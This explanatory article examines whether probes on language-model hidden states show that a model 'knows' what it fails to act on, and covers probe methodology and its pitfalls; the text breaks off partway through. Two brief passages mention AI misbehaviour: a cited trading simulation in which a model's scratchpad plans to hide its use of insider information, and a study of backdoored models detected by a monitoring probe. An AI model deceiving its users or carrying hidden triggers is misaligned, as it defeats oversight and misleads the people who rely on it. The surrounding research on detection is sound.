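# Whether decodable information shows that a language model knows what it fails to act on

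## The claim that a model knew, and the two kinds of evidence for it

In research on language models, a knowing-doing gap is a claimed difference between what a model knows and what its behaviour shows. When a model answers a question wrongly, it may have lacked the relevant information, or it may have had the information and failed to use it. Researchers who argue for the second explanation rely on two kinds of evidence. Some train a small classifier that recovers the right answer from numbers the model computes internally. Others point to reasoning text that the model wrote before answering, which contains the fact it then failed to use.

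*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tests whether models can work out who is to leave in "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". It is Mary with "told" and John with "promised", so a reader who always picks the nearest noun will get "promised" wrong. On 24 sentences of the "promised" type, in English, Chinese and German, a 0.6-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 picked the right person 25% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations was right about 90% of the time. This is the widest gap in the experiment, and the classifier's score is the best of many the researchers tried. Over all 48 sentences and two ways of asking, the same model averaged 51% and the best classifier reached 83%.

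### What a language model computes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the standard design, the transformer. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers of fixed length and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer changes a token's list in two steps. An attention step adds a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones, and a feedforward step then transforms the result for that position alone and adds the outcome. For the token at position i and layer l:

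h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + attention(i, l) + feedforward(i, l)

The list of numbers h(i, l) is the hidden state of that token at that layer. Because of the attention steps, the hidden state at "leave" can carry information about "promised", three words earlier. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

Qwen 2.5 7B, one of two models studied in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), has 28 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 3,584 numbers for each token. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces about ten million numbers.

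The model computes each token of its answer directly from a single hidden state, the one at the final position after the last layer. It multiplies that hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, roughly 152,000 tokens for Qwen 2.5 7B. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the program uses them to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Hidden states at earlier layers and positions affect the answer only to the extent that later computation carries information forward from them. A hidden state can therefore contain information that has no effect on what the model writes.

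### Probes and how researchers score them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. It is not part of the model. The linear version goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) by Alain and Bengio, who wanted to know what the individual layers of a neural network contribute. It computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

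where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−t), squeezes any number t into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability that the property is present. With a toy hidden state of three numbers, (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), weights (2, −1, 0) and b = −1, the sum is 1.6 + 1.2 + 0 − 1 = 1.8, and p is about 0.86.

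To train a probe, researchers collect inputs, label each one (hazardous or benign, true or false), run the language model on them and record the hidden states. An optimisation procedure then adjusts w and b so that p rises on the positive examples and falls on the negative ones, while the language model stays unchanged. Because the labels come from outside the language model, the probe is trained on correct answers for the task that the language model may never have received.

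A probe has to be tested on examples it wasn't trained on, because a probe with 3,584 weights can usually fit 400 training examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, held out 30% of their data for testing. Lu and colleagues, with only 48 sentences, trained on all but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each sentence.

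Many papers score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three positive cases the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative cases 0.5 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

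AUROC measures how well a system ranks cases, without a cut-off between yes and no. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases that a system flags, depends on the cut-off. If the toy probe flags everything above 0.45, it catches two of the three positives. If it flags only scores above 0.95, it catches none, but its AUROC is 0.83 either way. A model that has to answer YES or NO in effect applies a cut-off, so low sensitivity may mean only that the cut-off is badly placed. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance metrics in medical imaging, accordingly attaches little direct clinical meaning to a change in AUROC.

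### The inference, step by step

With these terms in place, the argument from a probe to a knowing-doing gap runs as follows.

1. A probe predicts a property from the model's hidden states, on examples that were not in its training set.
2. So the information is in the hidden states.
3. So the model has the information.
4. So the model knows it.
5. The model's behaviour ignores it.
6. So there is a knowing-doing gap.

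Steps 1 and 5 are measurements and the others are interpretation. The inference to step 2 is fairly safe, although a probe can also score well because it learned the task from its own training labels. Step 3 needs more evidence. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether the model uses the information the probe finds, and notes that early work largely assumed it did. Researchers train the probe after the language model and for a different task, so a high probe score shows that hidden states correlate with a property but not whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions.

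Step 4 depends on what "knows" means, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, treats it as debatable whether language models even have beliefs. The measurement in step 5 depends on how the researchers asked the question and scored the reply. In the grammar case, for instance, Lu and colleagues scored behaviour by checking which of two continuations the model made more probable. They might have measured something else if they had let the model write freely.

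The other kind of evidence is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer or action. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so this text can influence what follows. *Truth is Universal* (2024) cites an earlier study in which a language model traded stocks in a simulated environment. In its private scratchpad, the model wrote that it should "avoid admitting to having acted on insider information" and present the trade as the result of market analysis. The inference is shorter than with a probe. The fact appears in the text, so the model had it and therefore knew it, but what it did or told others disregards it. Anyone can read such text without training a classifier, but the argument assumes that the text reflects the process that actually produced the behaviour.

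### How the claim entered the field, and its many names

The contrast between what a model knows and what it says became prominent with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). To find what models know, they trained a linear probe without labels, requiring mainly that the probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation add up to one. The probe answered 71.2% of yes-no questions correctly on average, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. A few months later, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small non-linear network on the hidden states of two models with about 7 billion parameters each. It separated true from false sentences with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model.

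Researchers still make the claim in 2026, including in applied settings. Basu and colleagues report a "knowledge-action gap" in clinical triage, where probes on Qwen 2.5 7B reached an AUROC of 98.2% while the model's replies flagged 45.1% of the hazardous cases. Cheng and colleagues use "knowing-doing gap" for models that fail to call a calculator or a search engine when their hidden states suggest that they need one. Lu and colleagues describe a "behavior-probe gap" in grammar. Outsiders can read hidden states only when a developer releases the model's weights, and the models in these three studies range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the most capable commercial systems.

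Other papers use other names, among them "knowledge-prediction gap", and these do not all cover the same comparison. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) uses "behavior-concealed knowledge". Its 0.6-billion-parameter model answered YES to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion was valid, though half the conclusions were invalid, while probes recovered the right verdict with a score of 0.96. These probes predict the answer the model should have given. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) uses its title term for a case where probes detect that the context of a chain of arithmetic steps contains an error, but those probes did not indicate whether the final answer was correct. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) uses "representation-behavior gap" for geometric relations that a probe can recover but the model often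 does not express.

### Why the verdict matters

Supplying information through more training data, a document in the prompt or a search tool helps a model that lacks it, but may achieve little if the model already has the information and does not use it. Cheng and colleagues draw this distinction for tool use, and want models to get better both at recognizing when a tool is necessary and at acting on that recognition. Basu and colleagues' proposals include retraining the model on safety-critical cases and using the probe as an independent monitor that refers doubtful cases to a human. The monitor needs only steps 1 and 2 of the inference, because it works if hidden states predict the hazard, whatever the model does with them. Retraining a model to act on information it already has presupposes step 3.

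*Decodable but Not Actionable* reports that light retraining with LoRA, a technique that adds small trainable matrices to an otherwise frozen model, substantially improved the model's answers about geometric relations. But LoRA can change the hidden states as well as the way the model turns them into answers, so the improvement does not prove that the original model lacked only the right output mapping.

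Saying that a model "knew" also implies blame. A nurse who knew about a warning sign and did nothing is more at fault than one who missed it. Basu and colleagues write that their model "knows that it knows" yet still fails to act, and a reader without a technical background will probably take that to mean negligence. Azaria and Mitchell mostly keep "know" and "believes" in quotation marks in the body of their paper, but their title drops the quotation marks, has no hedge, and adds "lying". In their main experiment, the models didn't lie. The researchers wrote most of the false sentences themselves by swapping in a value from another row of a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"), and the model only processed them as input. A further test did use sentences that a model had generated, but a model can generate a false sentence by guessing, without lying.

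## What probe accuracy measures

A high probe score does not by itself show that the model has worked something out. In the triage study by Basu and colleagues, a probe separated hazardous messages from harmless ones using the model's hidden states. Those states are computed from the patient's message, which itself describes the hazard, so the probe may have learned to identify hazards that the model had not recognised.

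### The prompt already contains the answer

Take a prompt S, a hidden state R that the model computes from it, and a label T that a researcher wants to predict, such as hazardous or benign. Information theory measures the uncertainty about the label by its entropy H(T), in bits. A label that takes each of two values half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the label and the hidden state is the amount by which seeing the hidden state reduces the uncertainty:

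I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Because the model computes R from S by a fixed procedure, a basic theorem applies, the data-processing inequality. Processing S cannot add information about T:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

So the hidden state holds no more about the hazard than the message does.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) studied how much the hidden states of BERT, an earlier language model, reveal about grammar, for example whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then measure how much sentences reveal about their grammar, and nothing about BERT in particular. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether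 a probe found structure in the hidden states or just learned the task, because the two are the same in terms of information. Pimentel and colleagues also hold that researchers estimating the mutual information between hidden states and grammar should use the best-performing probe, however complex, because a weaker one underestimates it.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that hidden states are unique in the transformer design that current language models use. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. They show that if a model starts from random parameters and trains for any finite number of steps, two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token with probability one. For any two prompts, the distance between the hidden states is a very smooth function of the parameters,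 so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw misses it. They rule out the first case by constructing a setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. They then show that gradient descent does not push the parameters onto the thin set.

They also looked for counterexamples and found no two prompts with the same last hidden state among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs. Their recovery algorithm works through a prompt from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed hidden state. On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 124 million parameters, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error. The algorithm needs the hidden states at every position, and the researchers leave an efficient method that uses only the last one to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes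 that the components of a transformer are not invertible as mathematical functions, so language models count as invertible only over actual text, not over arbitrary inputs.

Nikolaou and colleagues infer that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. The same reasoning weakens the evidence from a probe that succeeds. If the prompt determines the label, so does the hidden state, even in an untrained model, because the theorem covers random parameters. A strong enough probe with enough data could therefore reach perfect accuracy on such a model. But the theorem guarantees only that different prompts produce different hidden states, and these can be very close together. At the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two were only 0.001 apart. A probe trained on limited data needs examples with the same label to lie together in some simple pattern, which the theorem does not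 guarantee.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

The usual repair is to stop imagining an all-powerful probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in code. In standard information theory these carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To everyone else they are useless until somebody does. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of permitted predictors and count only the information that a predictor in V can use:

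H_V(Y | X) = the lowest value, over all f in V, of the average of −log f[x](y)

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to the true label y given the input x, and ∅ means that the predictor gets no input. I_V is the V-information, which equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor.

An invented example shows how this differs from the data-processing argument. Suppose a prompt contains two facts, coded as x1 and x2, each 1 if true and 0 if false, with all four combinations equally common. The label is positive when exactly one fact is true. The best linear predictor given x1 and x2 assigns every case a probability of one half, so the V-information is 0 bits, although the two numbers determine the label. Now suppose one layer of the model adds the product x1·x2 to the hidden state. The sum x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 is 1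 for every positive case and 0 for every negative one, so a linear predictor can now get every case right, and the V-information is 1 bit. The layer has created no information in the standard sense, but it has done part of the classification. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, makes the same point about features, which can only make existing information more usable.

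The claim that the model "worked it out" can be tested by checking whether V-information about the label is higher for the hidden states than for the prompt, with the same V in both cases. This requires a score for each, estimated from a probe's average log loss on held-out cases. On a balanced yes-no label, a probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, and so extracts about 0.85 of the available 1 bit.

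Most researchers choose linear classifiers as V. A linear probe can do little computation of its own. It could not have multiplied x1 by x2 in the example, so its success there would mean that the model had already done so. Later layers can also easily pick up what a linear probe finds, because attention and feedforward steps begin by multiplying the hidden state by matrices, and the final vocabulary scores come from one such multiplication. Pimentel and colleagues grant that simple probes may reveal whether information has a form that later computation can exploit. They urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously, and name only the work of Xu and colleagues as a possible earlier attempt.

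Researchers who use linear probes assume that models represent properties as directions in the space of hidden states. Where that assumption fails, a linear probe scores low on something the model has computed. Li and colleagues trained a model on moves in the board game Othello and reported in 2023 that it represented the state of the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later decoded the same kind of board state with linear probes by labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. So a low score can also come from the researcher's choice of labels. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list "not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy cannot support. They add that when only a non-linear probe can find a property, either the model encodes it in a complicated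 form or the probe computes it from other features, and accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which.

### Random labels as a test of the probe

Linear probes are simple, but they can still fit random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence of that word, so that "dog" might always count as a past-tense verb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with the control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

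Suppose probe A scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, while probe B scores 92% and 60%. Probe A can learn nearly any labelling of these hidden states, so its 95% is weak evidence about how the model organises them. Probe B does much worse on random labels than on the real ones, which suggests that the hidden states make the real property easy to read. The table compares these invented probes with real ones that Hewitt and Liang trained on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

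| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented probe A | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Invented probe B | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| ELMo, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| ELMo, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| ELMo, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large non-linear probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read at the first layer, which would help a probe with any task it can solve by recognising words.

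Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and that penalising memorisation is odd for language, since speakers have to memorise words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) queries a model through prompts and scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that hidden states cannot encode random labels, so only the probe can have learned them. This explanation seems right to me for word-level controls, because the hidden state identifies the word and the word determines the random tag. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the probe alone learned the task.

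*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises random tags needs a long description, so it scores poorly on this measure even if its accuracy is high.

Most claims about a knowing-doing gap concern whole sentences or messages, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks there. If every triage message occurs only once, a random label assigned to a message in training cannot recur in the test set. Researchers can instead randomise labels over other structure that a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state, copied from a chain of thought into another run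 of the model, will make that run succeed. Earlier positions in the chain succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all hidden states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position does not explain their whole score.

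### Other baselines and the errors they catch

A classifier that sees only the input text can show whether surface wording predicts the labels. If most hazardous messages in a dataset mention chest pain, word counts will predict many of the labels, and a high probe score is no sign of medical judgement. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model's hidden states, recorded before it chose an action in a small symbolic world, reveal where an unchosen action would have led. On 293 pairs of test cases, the probe had a paired accuracy of 0.020, while a baseline with the text and the model's choice reached 0.195. A further experiment showed that a probe that can identify the chosen option may find the unchosen target by elimination. When Sion prevented this, accuracy was 52.1%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

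Comparing a probe with one trained on the first layer, or on fixed word vectors, catches probes that only recognise individual words. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. For English parts of speech, the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and a probe on fastText left 0.39, so the context that BERT adds reduced the uncertainty by 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. In six of the eleven languages they tested, the estimate for BERT was no better than for fastText. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the gain reached at most about 12%. The first-layer score in the triage study by Basu and colleagues provides the same check.

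A probe's accuracy on an untrained network with the same architecture and random parameters measures how much of its score doesn't depend on training. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded significant information even from random features, as one would expect if random networks also produce different activations for different prompts. Only the difference in accuracy between the trained and untrained networks can be attributed to what the model learned.

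A random split usually puts sentences with the same pattern in both the training and test sets, so a probe can score well by learning a template. In the "told" and "promised" sentences, the verb alone determines the answer, so a probe that only detects "promised" can be right. Testing it on verbs and constructions that were absent from training would show whether it had found anything more general. Leaving out one sentence at a time, as Lu and colleagues did, does not test this if other sentences with the same verb stay in the training set.

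When researchers choose the layer with the highest test accuracy, that accuracy can be high by chance. Suppose a model has 28 layers, none of them carries any information about a balanced yes-no label, and the test set has 48 items. Each layer's accuracy will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the 28 scores were independent, the best would average about 65%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, which reduces the effect, but researchers often also try several token positions and types of probe, which increases it. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and scoring it once on another avoids this problem. Barez and colleagues also ask researchers to report the trend across layers and the stability across random seeds and data splits, not just the peak accuracy.

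### Probes that find a correlate of truth

A probe can pass all these checks and still track something that only correlates with the labelled property in the data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false sentences. It failed to generalise to negated statements such as "The atomic number of hydrogen is not 34", which a probe that tracked truth should handle.

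The label-free method of Burns and colleagues has a different weakness. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that its main requirement, that the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, does not single out truth. A probe can meet this requirement by tracking any yes-no feature of a question, such as whether it ends in a particular word. If the question has the feature, the probe gives 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version, and otherwise it does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to one and the probe is fully confident, so it satisfies the method perfectly. When they added a random distracting word to the prompts, the unsupervised probes tended to detect that word instead of the right answer. The probes seemed to pick out whichever feature was most prominent in the hidden states.

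Since then researchers have explained part of the failure on negations. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes the hidden state of a simple statement, in models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, with two directions:

h ≈ m + t·g + t·n·q

Here m is an average, t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction g separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while the truth signal along q reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will tend to use the sum g + q. On negated statements the truth signal lies along g − q, and the dot product of these two directions is |g|² − |q|². If g and q are equally long, the probe does no better than chance, and if q is longer, it will tend to call true statements false. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe isolate g. This removes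 one correlate of truth, but g could still represent something else, such as what most people would agree with, and simple facts such as atomic numbers rarely separate the two.

Barez and colleagues describe a later experiment that raises a similar doubt. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied models with a planted backdoor, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They computed a direction from generic pairs, such as a question about whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". This direction separated triggered from normal prompts with an AUROC above 99%, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the size of the difference between the two groups of hidden states, which is large enough to show up along many directions. This accuracy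 is good enough for a monitor, but it is much weaker evidence that the model represented its own behaviour as dangerous, because a direction unrelated to danger might have separated the prompts too.

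## Information that models encode but do not use

A model may not use a property even when a probe passes every control and detects exactly the property it was designed to detect. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on data in which a grammatical property could not help with the task, then checking whether a probe could still find the property.

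### Training data in which tense never varies

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Ravichander and colleagues took a standard dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense therefore could not help a model tell an implied sentence from a contradicted one. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on the same number of pairs from the full dataset, where tense varies.

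They then froze the models and trained probes to tell past from present tense on a separate set of sentences that contained both. No target word appeared in both a probe's training and test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising verbs. They did the same for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and whether the object is. The table gives the probes' accuracy on one of their four model designs, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word. The network's states were averaged over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

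| Property | Word vectors at the start of training | Property varied in training | Property never varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Number of the subject | Pretrained | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Number of the object | Pretrained | 76.11% | 75.48% |
| Tense | Random | 63.75% | 63.07% |
| Number of the subject | Random | 68.50% | 69.12% |
| Number of the object | Random | 63.89% | 63.77% |

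With pretrained word vectors, probe accuracy was at most 2.6 points lower for models whose training data never varied in the probed property. This held across all four model designs and all three properties. Models trained only on past-tense data also did slightly better than the comparison models at inference on past-tense pairs (65.08% against 63.53% for the averaging network).

A parser assigned the tense labels, which matched those in the probing dataset only 89% of the time, so the past-tense data probably included some sentences in other tenses. The experiment also shows only that tense was not useful for the training task. Ravichander and colleagues did not change the tense information inside a trained model to see whether its answers would change.

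### Why unused information persists

Most of the tense information came with the pretrained word vectors, a widely used fixed set called GloVe. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell from about 83% to about 63%. If a model starts from pretrained vectors, a high probe score therefore doesn't show whether the information came from the pretraining or from the model's own training.

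The remaining 13 points above chance also did not depend on whether tense was useful. One plausible source is word identity, because random vectors still differ from word to word. A sentence's vector therefore keeps traces of words that tend to go with one tense, such as "yesterday" or "now".

In a synthetic experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used strings of letters without grammar as sentences. The first string implied the second if both began with the same letter, a or b, so "b" implied "bc" but not "acb". They inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings, regardless of the right answer. The model solved the task perfectly, and a probe could still tell whether a string contained a c 90.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for always guessing the more common answer.

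They also tried to remove the information by training the model against an adversary, a classifier trained to detect the c while the model is trained to make it fail. The adversary ended up no better than guessing, but a new probe still detected the c at least 94.5% of the time at every adversary strength they tried. In smaller models, the probes did worse although task accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that models retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

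Another reason transformers carry unused information forward is that their layers add to the hidden state, so information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Information that no later step uses does not affect the model's errors, so training creates little pressure to remove it.

Information that is useless for one prediction may also serve another. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separated three ways in which training can shape the hidden state at a given position:

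- Direct learning: the information helps to predict the very next token.
- Pre-caching: the information helps to predict later tokens, whose attention steps read it from this position.
- Circuit sharing: the information helps at some other position, and because the model applies the same parameters everywhere, it computes the information here too.

Rofin and colleagues studied a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. At a given point in a game, some squares have no bearing on which moves are legal next. Linear probes recovered the state of these squares less accurately than that of the relevant ones, but still better than chance. The researchers then repeated the training run and measured how much direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing each pushed the model towards representing a square. For the irrelevant squares, the effect of direct learning was indistinguishable from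 zero, with a 95% interval of −4.69 to 2.74 on their scale. The intervals for pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) were above zero.

The explanation differs by property. In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the average prediction error from 2.53 to 3.29 but barely changed how well probes recovered parts of speech, so simple grammar apparently develops because it helps predict the next word. This test requires repeating the whole training run, which is impractical for large models. For Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues could only remove features from the trained model and compare the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones.

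### Not used for this task, or never used

These experiments support different claims about use. Tense was of no use to a model that judged only past-tense sentences, but encoding tense, or something correlated with it, had evidently been useful when the word vectors were trained. An Othello square may be irrelevant to the next move but decisive three moves later. Showing that a model does not use information for one task therefore does not show that it never uses that information, which would be a claim about everything the model might be asked to produce.

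Researchers studying knowing-doing gaps usually score one answer, so they can miss other ways the model uses the information. Suppose a probe finds a hazard in the hidden state at the end of a patient's message, and the model does not flag the case. The same information might still affect the advice the model gives two sentences later. An experiment that scores only the flag can show that the information did not determine the flag, but not that the model never used it.

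Properly testing whether a model uses decodable information requires changing its hidden states. Amnesic probing deletes a property from the hidden states and checks whether the predictions change. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that deleting the nesting depth of brackets, which probes could decode, barely affected performance on the task.

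### Do probe scores predict behaviour in transformers?

Ravichander and colleagues tested models that were tiny by current standards, and none were transformers. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked a related question about 32 open transformers with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. If probes measure the grammatical knowledge that a model acts on, models with better probe scores should also behave more grammatically.

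They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets, each with 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable. For example, "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" is acceptable, but the same sentence with "aggravates" is not. The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

Their main probe looks for the parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In the example, "vase" is linked to "prints" and "prints" to "aggravate", so "vase" and "aggravate" are two links apart. The probe learns a matrix B such that

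‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j

where h_i and h_j are the hidden states of the two words. Its score is the share of true links it recovers: four out of six gives 67%. A second version of this probe constrains the matrix, and a third type of probe predicts which word each word depends on. Agarwal and colleagues trained all of them on a collection of parsed sentences, mostly choosing the best layer for each model on that collection, and then applied them to the acceptable BLiMP sentences.

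They also trained control probes to predict the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, using only pairs of words with the same part of speech. Scores on these probes should reflect the general quality of the hidden states without measuring syntax. For each probe, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's BLiMP accuracy from its score on that probe.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
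|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Tree distance, constrained matrix | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Word that each word depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the layers chosen for tree distance | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the layers chosen for the third probe | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model scoring 10 points higher on the probe scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation between models that the line explains, and it can fall slightly below zero when the line explains nothing. No syntax probe was a statistically significant predictor of accuracy. The only significant predictor was a control probe, which does not measure syntax, and its effect was tiny.

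Agarwal and colleagues then split the benchmark into 13 grammatical phenomena. Two of the three syntax probes predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, the agreement of words such as "himself" with what they refer to. The control probe did about as well at predicting accuracy on another, irregular word forms. A single correlation of this kind is therefore weak evidence that syntax in the hidden states explains the behaviour.

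They also looked at individual sentences. For the pair about the vase, a model plausibly needs the link between "prints" and "aggravate" to choose the right verb form. On three of the four difficult test sets, most models showed only 40% to 60% agreement between whether the probe found the relevant link and whether the model chose the right sentence. Chance would produce similar figures. If a probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model is right on 60% of pairs, with no connection between the two, they agree in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

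This evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that probing does not predict performance "at all". An adjusted R² of 0.049 across 32 models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is possible. Many of the models also score high on BLiMP, which leaves little variation to predict. The results do show that a model's score on these probes is a poor guide to how it will handle grammar. They do not show that the models ignore syntax, because Agarwal and colleagues tested only English and did not intervene on hidden states.

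The choice of property to probe for also matters, since whole parse trees may contain much that a model doesn't need in order to choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates". Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, probed instead for whether a sentence is grammatical, in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They fitted it to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. It then separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 13.4% of the BLiMP test sets for the smallest model and 94.0% for the largest.

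Li and Kim also had the probe choose between the two sentences of each pair, to compare it directly with the models' probabilities. The probe did up to 13.4 points worse than the probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points better in larger ones. On some test sets the probe did better in nearly all models, and on others the probabilities did better. So decoding can do better or worse than behaviour, and when the probabilities do better, the model's behaviour reveals a distinction that the probe misses.

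### Detecting an error without predicting its consequences

Goel and colleagues studied a case closer to a reported knowing-doing gap. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, then made corrupted versions in which one earlier answer is wrong, for example from computing 3 + 3 instead of 3 × 3, and the later steps are consistent with that wrong answer. They used five types of error and tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

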